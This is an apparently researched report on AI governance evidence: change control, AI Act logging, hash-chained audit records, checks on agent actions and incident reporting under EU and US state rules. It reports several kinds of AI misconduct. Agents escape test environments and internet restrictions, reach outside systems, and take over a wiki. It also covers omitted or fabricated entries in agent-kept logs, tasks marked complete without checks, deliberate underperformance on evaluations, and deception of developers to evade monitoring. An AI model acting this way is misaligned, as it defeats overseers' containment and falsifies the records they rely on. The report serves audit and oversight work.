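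A company can also switch off the faulty tool or suspend access while it tests a repair. That costs money and may harm customers who rely on the model, but the company no longer has to choose between leaving a known fault in place and releasing an untested fix. For faults that can't wait, the change procedure can include an emergency route, in which two named people approve a narrow fix immediately and the full review follows within days. An auditor can count how often the company uses this route. If a third of all changes are emergencies, the route has probably become a way to avoid review.

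The objection is stronger for high-risk systems. Suppose the vendor of the ranking software discovers that it undervalues applicants who took parental leave, and retrains it to remove the bias. The retraining changes the software's accuracy, so it may be a substantial modification that requires a new assessment, and the biased version could stay in use until that assessment is finished. A recruitment vendor carries out the assessment itself and needs to repeat only the affected parts, which limits the delay. A medical device maker may have to wait for an outside assessor. Both could avoid much of the delay by describing this kind of correction, with its tests and limits, in the first assessment.

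Even urgent fixes are worth some testing, because they can cause harm too. A filter written in an hour to block weapons advice might also block a hospital's questions about treating an infection. Running a few dozen saved test questions would probably reveal this before the filter reached customers.

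## Test results, logs and technical files as evidence

An engineer can check that a new filter works by running a few dozen saved questions. An auditor can use that test a year later only if somebody has kept the answers and can show which model and filter produced them. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires two main kinds of evidence. Technical documentation describes the system and how the provider tested it, and logs record events automatically as the system runs.

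### Technical documentation and logs under the AI Act

Article 11 requires the provider to prepare the technical documentation before releasing the system and to keep it up to date, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents, including the system's intended purpose, its version and how that version relates to earlier ones, and the other hardware and software it interacts with. It also requires test logs and test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible.

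For the applicant-ranking software, this file would contain the 90% limit and the signed report on the old applications. It would not show how the software ranked a particular applicant on a given day, so an auditor would need the logs to check that.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after release, and oversee its daily operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as software that looks for a wanted person's face in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result.

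The maker of the ranking software has no such list. It could log every applicant's score and the software version, or it could log little more than when a recruiter opened the program. The second log would be almost useless to someone investigating an unfair rejection.

| Record | How long to keep it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation of a high-risk system | 10 years after release | AI Act, Article 18 |
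| Automatic logs of a high-risk system | At least six months | AI Act, Article 19 |
| Quality system documents about an AI system | At least the system's lifetime | Draft EN 18286 |
| Descriptions of a general-purpose model's evaluations and safeguards | At least 10 years after release | GPAI Code |
| Serious-incident records for such a model | At least five years | GPAI Code |

The six-month period is a minimum. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the provider must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Suppose the software rejects an applicant in January and she complains in September. If the company keeps logs for only six months, it has already deleted the record of her ranking, while the file describing the software's average performance will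 be kept for years. Rejected applicants often take a while to suspect a problem, so a recruitment company would find it hard to argue that six months suits the purpose.

### What makes a record usable

CEN-CENELEC's draft of EN 18286 requires the provider to identify each document, for example by title, date, author or reference number, and keep it legible and traceable. The same applies to documents from outside, such as a laboratory's report on bias. Any change needs approval from the function that approved the original, or from another designated function that has the background information. An engineer therefore can't lower the 90% limit in a test plan without this approval. An authority's request for evidence can also cover the automatic logs that the provider controls.

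A company can follow all these rules and still file a document that proves very little. An auditor would want to establish six things about a biosecurity test report.

| Quality | What the auditor wants to know | What could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Who or what produced the result? | Raw outputs straight from the test server, and a signature |
| Date | Did it exist before the release decision? | A time stamp from a system the testers do not control |
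| Version | Which model, prompt, tools and filters does it cover? | The identifier of the released package |
| Completeness | Did the team leave out any runs? | The computing cluster's own list of jobs |
| Integrity | Has anyone changed it since? | A digital fingerprint that an outsider holds |
| Reproducibility | Would another team get a consistent result? | The saved questions, code and settings |

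Completeness is the hardest property to establish from the report itself. If the team ran the test four times and filed only the lowest score, the report would still be genuine, correctly dated, unaltered and perhaps reproducible. Only a record that the team did not write, such as the cluster's list of jobs, would reveal the other three runs.

### What a safety test must leave behind

Suppose the report gives the model's score as 12%, well below the limit of 20%. An outsider can't tell much from that score without knowing how many tasks there were, what a trained biologist would have scored, and whether the model attempted every task.

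The GPAI Code requires a Model Report to include all evaluation results relevant to understanding a systemic risk. According to Samwald and colleagues, the report must also describe the tests and tasks, the scoring method, and how the developer ran the evaluation and elicited the model's abilities. It must compare the scores with human results where applicable, and across model versions and test settings.

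The way refusals are scored can reverse a test's conclusion. Suppose a model solved 12 of 100 tasks, failed 48 and refused 40. If refusals count as failures, its score is 12%, which is below the limit. If they are excluded, it solved 20% of the 60 tasks it attempted, which is no longer below the limit. Nobody knows how it would have done on the other 40, and it might solve some of them for a user who found a way around the refusals. The Code requires evaluation teams to have enough engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that artificially lower the results.

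Elicitation means bringing out everything a model can do, for example through better prompts, more computing per answer, extra tools or further training. Under the Code, testers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misusers in the developer's own risk scenario, and give the model at least the tools it is likely to have in real use. They must also minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. If the scenario involves a group that can retrain the model, a test with ordinary prompts is too weak, and the record must be detailed enough for an outsider to notice this. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so an inspector might reasonably question a record that shows two days of prompting.

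The developer must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples will usually reveal a common fault but can easily miss a rare one. In the test above, they would have about a 93% chance of including a refusal. If a software bug had spoiled five of the 100 answers, they would have about a 23% chance of including a spoiled one. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the developer must add any other transcript that materially affects how people understand the risk. An inspector should also ask how the developer drew the samples, because an employee could keep redrawing until all five looked harmless.

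To show that a result is reproducible, a developer can have a third party repeat the evaluation or securely give the AI Office the data, code and settings. But a reproducible score can still mislead. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example from CatchBench, Zhao's own benchmark for methods that flag AI agents with more access than their task needs. On a scale from 0 to 1, one set of rules scored 0.654 overall, only slightly more than the 0.601 scored by a method that flags every agent.

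The rules' results also ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 across six data sources. On the source where the rules scored highest, a method that read only the order of the entries scored a perfect 1.000 because of how the dataset was built. The records of a safety test should therefore include results for each source and a comparison with a trivial method.

### How a hash chain exposes altered records

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint. In a hash chain, each record's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, a study of AI coding agents, build their log this way:

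Hᵢ = SHA-256(Hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is record number i, Hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, ‖ means joining the two, and SHA-256 is a widely used hash function.

SHA-256 is tedious to calculate by hand, so this example uses a far weaker substitute. A team runs its biosecurity test on three models, which score 12, 21 and 15. The second model fails because its score is above the limit of 20. To calculate each fingerprint, the team multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the new test score, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts at 0.

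| | Honest log | Second score altered, chain recalculated | Second test never logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | Score 12, fingerprint 12 | Score 12, fingerprint 12 | Score 12, fingerprint 12 |
| Test 2 | Score 21, fingerprint 393 | Score 19, fingerprint 391 | No record |
| Test 3 | Score 15, fingerprint 234 | Score 15, fingerprint 172 | Score 15, fingerprint 387 |

In the original log, the second fingerprint is 31 × 12 + 21 = 393. If someone later changes the 21 to 19, the calculation gives 391, and the mismatch with the stored 393 reveals the change. A forger who controls the whole log could also recalculate the fingerprints from that point on. The new chain would be consistent, but its last fingerprint would be 172. An auditor who had kept a copy of the original last fingerprint, 234, would know that someone had rewritten the log.

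In the last column, nobody ever recorded the failed test. The records of the other two tests form a valid chain ending in 387, and the auditor has no earlier fingerprint that contradicts it. Numbering the records wouldn't reveal the omission, because the third test would become record number two.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) explains that a fingerprint held outside the company proves that a file existed by a certain time and has not changed since, but not that its contents are true or that the company captured everything. The company and whoever checks the file must also use the same fixed format, because reordering an event's fields would change its fingerprint and cause a false alarm.

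Chained logs need fairly little storage and processing time. Khan and Kumar K S found that their log took up a fifth of the space of the raw transcripts, and their prototype could check about 126,000 events per second.

### Records of what AI agents did

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to act on its own, and the software that runs it often writes the only log of its actions. Brömme reports that investigators documented attempts to fake, edit or delete transcript evidence during the Hugging Face incident. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

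Zhao's remedy starts with the company's claim about its agent, which is auditable only if four things are settled before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and dates covered, the records required and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" fails because it specifies none of these. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records.

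Zhao gives the hypothetical example of a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. An auditor can test a narrower claim, that every email with an attachment the agent sent outside the firm in March fell within a permission naming the recipient and the attachment, and that a signed-in person had approved that permission beforehand. The auditor compares the agent's log with two logs the agent does not write, one from the server that issues permissions and one from the gateway that delivers the mail.

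All three logs match for one email. For another, somebody clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the permission server has no matching entry. If the server's log is complete, this email alone contradicts the claim about March. The auditor can't reach a verdict on a third email because the firm lost the server's log for that hour. The auditor reports the loss separately and does not treat it as proof of a violation. The gateway also recorded four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log lists only three, even though that log's signatures and hash chain are valid. The gateway doesn't record who was using the account, so the auditor can't tell whether the agent or a person sent the extra email.

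The firm's claim is much harder to support than to refute. Zhao proves this with two hypothetical histories that have identical agent logs. In one, every email had permission. In the other, the agent also sent an email without permission and left it out of its log. An auditor who reads only the agent's log cannot distinguish the two histories, and so can never soundly conclude that the claim is true. The proof assumes that the independent logs are accurate.

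Zhao has not tested the method on a real agent, and nobody can tell from a log whether the person who approved an email understood it. But the advice is sound and fairly easy to follow. Important actions should go through a system the agent doesn't control, and that system should keep its own record. Article 12 of the AI Act requires logging, but it doesn't require a second system to keep a record.

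An agent's statement that it has finished a job deserves similar caution. In 45 real coding sessions, Khan and Kumar K S found 322 tasks that an agent had marked complete after editing code. For 186 of these (58%), no test or other check took place between the edit and the task being marked complete. Much of that code may have worked, but the logs contained no evidence that it did.

### Compliance checks written as code

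Some engineers want to produce compliance evidence automatically while a model trains. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) adapts OSCAL, a NIST format that lets software read security controls and the results of checking them. The US government's approval programme for cloud services already requires OSCAL. The paper adds 16 properties for AI, including the limit a result must meet, the reason for that limit, and the risk it addresses.

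The system has three layers. In the policy layer, a compliance officer writes each control as a few lines in a file, such as "the ratio between groups must be at least 0.8". The evidence layer runs seven automatic recorders during training, which capture details such as fingerprints of the data and model, the software installed and the hardware used. The enforcement layer calculates each result and compares it with the limit. If a result fails, the system logs the failure, issues a warning or halts training, depending on the setting. It also opens a repair item for each failure.

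The first trial used a credit-scoring model and a public dataset of 1,000 German borrowers.

| Check | Result | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance between good and bad credit risks in the data | 0.429 | Above 0.20 | Pass |
| Ratio between women and men in the data | 0.818 | Above 0.80 | Pass |
| Ratio between age groups in the data | 0.286 | Above 0.50 | Fail |
| Accuracy of the trained model | 0.795 | At least 0.70 | Pass |
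| Gap between women and men in the model's decisions | 0.012 | Below 0.10 | Pass |

The system detected the age disparity and opened a repair item for it. The disparity remained because the researchers had reweighted the data to correct only for gender. They say another round of work would have to fix it before release.

The gender ratio is more troubling because the study gives two values and does not explain the difference. The results table gives 0.818, which passes the 0.80 threshold, but the text gives 0.787, which would fail. The 0.787 comes from "positive" rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men. These are exactly the shares of women (109 of 310) and men (191 of 690) labelled as bad credit risks in the dataset, so "positive" seems to mean a bad rating. Calculated on good ratings, the ratio is about 0.90, which passes. A program can correctly compare any of these numbers with the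 threshold, but somebody has to notice that they measure different things.

The second trial used a ready-made model that labels 105 anatomical structures in body scans. The system produced 37 results across patient groups, but the study does not publish their values, so the trial shows little beyond the software's ability to run on a second, very different kind of model. Neither trial involved a language model, and the design does not cover the provider's organisational duties or general-purpose models with systemic risk. The researchers did not test whether auditors work faster or reach better conclusions with these files. The lead author also founded the company that maintains the software.

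A shared format could still be valuable, particularly once Illinois requires large developers to publish machine-readable summaries of their risk assessments. A researcher could then compare dozens of models in minutes. But the developers would have to agree on what each field means. If one counts refusals as failures and another leaves them out, a program will rank their biosecurity scores even though the scores aren't comparable.

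### Which requirements a program can check

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues describe compliance as "an infrastructure problem". That is true of the parts that can be checked by making a comparison, reading a date or confirming that a file exists, but most legal duties also have a part that can't be checked in these ways.

| Requirement | What a program can check | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|
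| Test plans with limits (draft EN 18286) | The score meets the limit, and the limit came first | Whether the limit suits the purpose |
| Logging (AI Act, Article 12) | The system records the chosen events, and the chain is intact | Whether those events would reveal a risk |
| Human oversight (AI Act, Article 14) | A named person approved the action beforehand | Whether that person understood it and felt able to refuse |
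| Evaluation records (GPAI Code) | Each relevant evaluation has five samples | Whether the testers tried hard enough |
| Reasons for release (GPAI Code) | The Model Report contains a justification | Whether the risk is acceptable |

In the credit-scoring trial, the policy file has a field for the reason behind each limit. For the gender ratio, the reason given is the "four-fifths rule", an American guideline from 1978 on hiring. A program can confirm that the field is filled in, but a person has to judge whether an American hiring rule is a good reason to accept a disparity in European lending. A file would also pass every format check if it repeated the study's mistake of placing the scan-reading model under the AI Act's list of sensitive uses. Medical devices come under the Act through product law, with a later deadline.

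Automation helps auditors exercise judgement by freeing them from matching dates and version numbers. It also records evidence as events happen, which makes the evidence harder to alter to look better. The danger is that companies will favour the requirements that software can mark as passed.

### Privacy and trade secrets

The most useful logs are often the most dangerous to keep, because they can expose personal data and passwords. A full log from the ranking software would contain thousands of people's career histories. Khan and Kumar K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in the raw logs of 16 of their 45 coding sessions. Many were repeats or uncertain matches. The high-confidence matches came down to five distinct keys, any one of which could give a thief access.

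Their own log stores no content. A filter removes sensitive text before anything reaches the log, which records only which file an agent edited, when, and whether a check followed. An auditor could use it to find untested changes but couldn't read what the agent wrote. For the ranking software, a log like this would protect applicants' privacy but make it nearly impossible to investigate their complaints.

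Brömme suggests keeping the full records inside the company, under access controls, and sending only their fingerprints outside. The company can later show an auditor the original, and the auditor can confirm that it hasn't changed. If an applicant has a right to have her data erased, the company can delete the record and leave its fingerprint in place so that the chain stays valid, although nobody can then check what the record said. The company should mix a random value into each record before computing its fingerprint, because otherwise anyone could work out the contents of a short entry by trying likely names until a fingerprint matched.

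Trade secrets are easier to handle, since the law can let a regulator see what competitors may not. Under the GPAI Code, the AI Office receives the Model Report with only the redactions that national security laws require, and the Office is legally bound to keep it confidential. Any public summary can leave out sensitive commercial information and details whose disclosure would weaken the safeguards. Some secrecy is justified, because transcripts of a biosecurity test might help someone build a weapon. But it also means that an independent biologist who suspects the testers gave up too early usually cannot see the prompts they used.

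The Code also bars a developer from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' tests without their express permission, so the developer cannot use them to train a model to pass the tests. The evaluators therefore have to keep these records themselves, and an auditor who wants to check an external test may need to get the transcripts from them.

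## Detecting, reporting and correcting incidents

Records of tests and everyday operation become most valuable after something has gone wrong. But according to the preamble of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, information about the events leading up to a serious incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the developer notices the incident. The Code's signatories therefore have to start collecting this information in advance.

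Suppose that in March 2028, when all the rules apply, a thief copies the weights of a frontier model, and nobody is hurt. The developer has signed the GPAI Code, is large enough to face every duty in the three state laws, and sells a recruitment tool built on the same model. It has to find out what happened, decide whom to tell, and prevent another theft.

### Detection, triage and preserving evidence

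Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March, a monitoring program flags a large transfer from the server that holds a model's weights. The alert is the first record of the incident, and it should show the time, the account involved and the rule that triggered it.

Many incidents come to light outside the company. Under the GPAI Code, signatories are to look for them in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to tell customers and others how to report them. CEN-CENELEC's draft of EN 18286 requires a provider to have procedures for its professional users to report serious incidents and suspend use of the system. If an employer runs the recruitment tool on its own servers, the vendor may have no other way to find out about a fault.

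A company can also find incidents by searching its old logs. In July and August 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three incidents in which its models had left their test environments and reached real systems, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. Two affected companies had not noticed until Anthropic told them. A developer that has reported no incidents may therefore not have searched thoroughly.

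The next step is triage, or judging how serious an alert is and who needs to deal with it. The engineer on duty writes a short note with a severity rating, the known facts, the open questions and the time. Several legal deadlines depend on when the company knew something, so an investigator may later rely on this note more than on the polished report. Regulators need a triage system too, and Singer and colleagues list it among the early design choices California must make.

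The company must also preserve evidence before anyone repairs the server. Staff suspend the automatic deletion of logs, copy the server's contents, and open an evidence register that lists each file, its fingerprint and everyone who has handled it. They keep the register where the suspicious account can't access it. Under the AI Act's *Article 73*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider of a high-risk system may not alter it in a way that could affect a later evaluation of an incident's causes until it has informed the authorities. This could conflict with the need to stop the harm quickly. Taking a full copy first usually resolves the problem, because the company can then block the account or switch off a faulty feature without destroying the evidence.

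At 3 p.m. on Tuesday, the security team confirms that the transferred file contains the model's weights and that an outsider took it.

### What counts as a reportable incident

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an AI system failure that directly or indirectly causes a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which industry has broadly criticized.

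The American definition of a critical safety incident is narrower in most respects. The Illinois General Assembly's text, which closely follows the other two states' laws, covers four situations:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
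- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

| Regime | What the company must report | Deadline for the first report | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Serious incidents | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 for the rest | Awareness of the incident, but the report is due immediately once a causal link is established or reasonably likely |
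| Draft EN 18286, clause 9.5 | Serious incidents | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 10 for a death; 15 for the rest | An established or reasonably plausible causal link triggers the duty; the clause does not say when the days begin |
| GPAI Code, Commitment 9 | Serious incidents, with serious cybersecurity breaches listed separately | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for the rest | Awareness that the model was involved |
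| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days | Discovery of the incident |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |

Illinois and California also require developers to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

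When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how long it is. California's deadline runs from when a company "discovers" an incident, so a company that waits for a complete investigation before it counts the incident as discovered could take weeks without missing the deadline. That is harder in Illinois, where the 72 hours begin once the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. In Europe, a provider that relied only on the draft standard might count 15 days from when it found a causal link and miss the Act's deadline, which runs from when the provider became aware of the incident.

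The 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed its high-risk rules in sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026 and is in a later chapter, so on a literal reading it already applies. However, the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 probably has little practical effect until December 2027.

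Providers also lack final guidance on Article 73. The European Commission published a draft and a reporting template in 2025 and took comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but it does not appear to have been published by early December. The Commission has issued a separate template for general-purpose models with systemic risk, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

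### Where the company must report the stolen weights

Of these regimes, only the GPAI Code clearly covers the theft. Its five-day category expressly includes exfiltration of model weights, which it defines as access or transfer by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor. If the company became aware on Tuesday afternoon, it must report to the AI Office by Sunday 12 March. A cautious company would count from Monday's alert and report a day earlier.

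The company could still argue that a theft without further harm is not a serious incident and need not be reported. The Code's glossary gives priority to the AI Act's definitions, and the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity. But this reading would make the Code's explicit reference to weights nearly pointless, and the theft might itself count as serious harm to property. A signatory that wants to use the Code as evidence of compliance would be unwise to rely on this argument.

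Article 73 probably doesn't apply, because the recruitment tool has not malfunctioned or harmed anyone. That could change if the thief also took job applicants' records, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

The three state laws exclude the theft because it injured nobody. Even if the company claimed to have lost property worth more than $1 billion, the theft would not be a catastrophic risk unless the model had done something on the statute's list, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight. A fall in the company's share price doesn't count as damage either under the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text.

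The answer may change later. Suppose that on Monday 3 April the company learns that somebody used the stolen model to make a toxic gas, which seriously injured a neighbour.

| Regime | Theft with no injury | After the injury |
|---|---|---|
| GPAI Code | Report to the AI Office by 12 March | Report the injury to the AI Office by 18 April |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Probably outside the definition | Probably still outside, since the recruitment tool played no part |
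| California SB 53 | Outside the definition | Report to the Office of Emergency Services by 18 April |
| New York RAISE Act | Outside the definition | Report to the office in the Department of Financial Services by 6 April |
| Illinois SB 315 | Outside the definition | Report to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General by 6 April |

The company should record each decision not to report an incident, with the facts it relied on, the definition it applied and the name of the person who decided. It should also set a date to review the decision. Without this record, an auditor can't distinguish a reasoned decision from an oversight.

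The state definitions seem badly suited to the theft of model weights. Stolen weights could let someone run a dangerous model without its safeguards, and a state that learns of the theft only after an injury can't prepare for it. The company could still face a penalty if the stolen model was unreleased and the company had broken its framework's rules for protecting the weights.

### The first report and the search for a cause

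Commitment 9 of the GPAI Code requires a first report to cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the material showing its involvement, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. A first report is necessarily incomplete, so the company must state what it doesn't yet know. The Illinois report is much shorter and covers the date, the reason the event qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened.

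After the first report, the GPAI Code requires an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. In Illinois, a developer that learns more "may file an amended report", so updates are optional.

The full GPAI report includes a root-cause analysis, which explains how the incident happened and why it was possible. The Code calls for the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. This list fits a case where a chatbot gave dangerous advice better than a theft in which the model produced no output.

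In the example, investigators find that the thief used the account of a contractor who had left in January. The company's written rule was to close every account on the holder's last day, but nobody had closed this one.

### From a nonconformity to a correction that works

The open account is a nonconformity, but an incident doesn't always involve one. If the thief had used a previously unknown software flaw, the company might have followed every rule, and investigators would have to assess whether the rules were good enough. CEN-CENELEC's draft requires a provider to review its quality management system when an incident investigation shows it to be inadequate.

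Clause 9.6 of the draft sets out how to handle a nonconformity. It is meant for high-risk systems, but the method works just as well for the security of a general-purpose model. The company first fixes the immediate problem by closing the account and changing the server's access keys. It then checks how far the problem extends and finds four more open accounts belonging to former contractors.

Closing these accounts corrects the fault but doesn't remove its cause. The security team learns from the personnel system when an employee leaves, but the purchasing department handles contractors and has no link to the security team. The corrective action is to create that link, and the company opens a record for it.

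The draft also requires the company to review whether the correction worked. In April, a tester creates an account for an imaginary contractor, ends the contract and checks that access stops that day. In June, the security team checks all contractors who have left since the change against the list of open accounts. The results go into the corrective-action record, which the company can close only if both checks succeed. Companies certified under ISO/IEC 42001 should already have a similar procedure, since the draft adapts the clause from that standard.

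The GPAI Code is weaker on this point because its definition of a resolved incident does not require proof that the corrective measures worked. An incident counts as resolved once the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The company could therefore file its final report while the thief still has the weights and before anyone has tested the new link between the systems. An inspector should ask for the later checks as well.

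### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in a training run at OpenAI got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

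北京商报 reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, which reached human reviewers three minutes later. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 25 September and described it as less severe than its earlier ones. It added controls at two layers of its defences and decided not to resume that training run. The training had already penalised this kind of escape, so OpenAI planned further measures in the next run to keep the model to its task.

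OpenAI then made wider corrections. In October, it said that it would no longer give frontier models internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). By mid-November it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also makes incident investigations one of the three parts of the company's guidelines for training safety cases. OpenAI says its strongest models now continually test the containment. These tests could check whether the correction works, but an auditor would need their results to judge whether it does.

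The event probably didn't meet any legal definition of a reportable incident then in force. Nothing in the published accounts suggests death, injury, property damage or disrupted infrastructure, so the event doesn't easily fit the AI Act's definition. Reaching a public chatbot is also hard to call a "serious cybersecurity breach" under the GPAI Code. The event looks more like a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not.

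The deception category in California's law is the closest match. The agent got past one of its developer's controls, and no published account describes the training run as a test designed to elicit such behaviour. But the law also requires deception of the developer and a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could say that the agent simply found a gap and that monitoring caught it. The published facts don't show whether the agent tried to hide what it was doing.

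No public account shows that OpenAI reported the September event to any authority, though a confidential report is possible. In November, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The question about the number of incidents suggests that the Commission did not believe it had a complete list.

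OpenAI has reported other incidents to the EU. It told the AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face in July, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), which concludes that the law required a report in that case but may not in future ones. OpenAI also filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), a consultant argues that the takeover doesn't obviously meet the Act's definition, since it caused no evident serious harm. The agents' activity dated back to the spring, and OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew about it for weeks before the company said anything publicly. The Commission confirmed that it had received the report but did not disclose when, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported the incident "without undue delay",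 as Article 55 requires.

### What California has received

California's Office of Emergency Services runs a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. Large developers also use it to send summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The office's page on the portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, does not give the number of reports received, and the office appears not to have published it elsewhere in the eleven months since the law took effect.

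The first official figures should come in an annual summary, which the office must produce from January 2027. CalMatters notes that the summary will be anonymised and that the underlying reports are exempt from public-records requests. Few companies train frontier models, so readers might still guess which company a detailed description refers to. To prevent this, the office may remove details that other developers could have learned from.

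The count could be low even if every company obeys the law, so a summary that recorded no critical safety incidents in 2026 would be weak evidence that the year was safe. The Hugging Face attack was the year's best-known AI safety incident, but it may fall outside California's definition. No public account describes an injury or damage approaching $1 billion, which leaves only the deception category. Because the attack began in a cybersecurity test, a company could argue about the test's purpose and about whether the models deceived their developer.

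### Under-reporting and near misses

The company that would have to report an event also decides whether the event meets the definition. Reporting may lead to an investigation, lawsuits and bad publicity, and an unreported event may never be discovered. Before California's law took effect, only three of the 13 companies studied by a Stanford group regularly reported incidents, according to CalMatters.

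Penalties give large developers some incentive to report incidents. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces the same maximum penalties as one that breaks its framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but face no such penalty.

The GPAI Code tries to make reporting less risky. Its preamble states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and Hennis thinks this helps to explain why OpenAI reported the wiki incident. But the sentence doesn't stop a regulator or a court from using the facts in the report.

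Near misses could reveal a weakness before it hurts anyone. The Code requires signatories to consider them when identifying risks and when reviewing their Frameworks and Model Reports. Hennis describes this as a tier of tracking below formal reporting. The two overlap slightly, because a full incident report must include any connected patterns the signatory has found, such as data on near misses. But the AI Office may never learn of a near miss that isn't connected to a serious incident, unless the near miss leads to an updated Framework or Model Report.

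One remedy would be to require companies to report a periodic count of near misses, with a short description of each type. They would need a common definition, because otherwise the most careful developer would report the most near misses and look the most dangerous. Regulators can also look for unreported incidents. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups urge the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare. Reports from whistleblowers and the public offer another check, and California and Illinois both provide for reports from the public.

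### Confidential and duplicate reports

Confidentiality makes it easier for companies to be candid, and some reports would be dangerous to publish because a description of how a thief reached the weights could help another thief. But secrecy prevents other developers from fixing the same weakness. The Illinois agency doesn't have to produce its first anonymised summary until January 2029, so a lesson from an incident in January 2027 could take two years to reach them that way. Regulators could shorten the wait by sending developers a technical warning that doesn't name the company, as long as the details of the flaw wouldn't identify it.

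A developer may also have to report the same incident several times. After the injury in the example, it would owe reports to authorities in the EU and three American states, with two deadlines and several forms. Its security staff would be answering lawyers' questions when they were most needed elsewhere. The developer should keep one master incident file containing every field that any regime requires and draw each report from it, which also reduces the risk that two authorities receive conflicting accounts.

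Lawmakers have begun to reduce the overlap. Article 73 limits what some providers must report if other EU laws already impose equivalent duties, and the Commission's draft guidance covers how the duties fit together. The draft is meant to align with a common reporting framework from the OECD, an international organisation of mostly rich countries. The 2026 amendments put the AI Office in charge of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and it will receive incident reports about the systems it supervises, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The developer in the example could therefore report incidents involving either its model or its recruitment tool to the same office.

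Illinois has a broader solution, but it depends on the federal government. The state can designate a federal regime whose reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to its own, and a developer that complies with that regime then counts as complying with the Illinois law to the same extent. Under the engrossed text, the federal regime must also require independent audits similar to those in Illinois, so a federal law that only created a single national reporting form would not qualify.

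## Independent audits

A developer writes most of its own safety records and decides which events to report. An independent auditor can check those records and decisions, but only if the developer grants access to its files. The value of the audit also depends heavily on which question the auditor has to answer.

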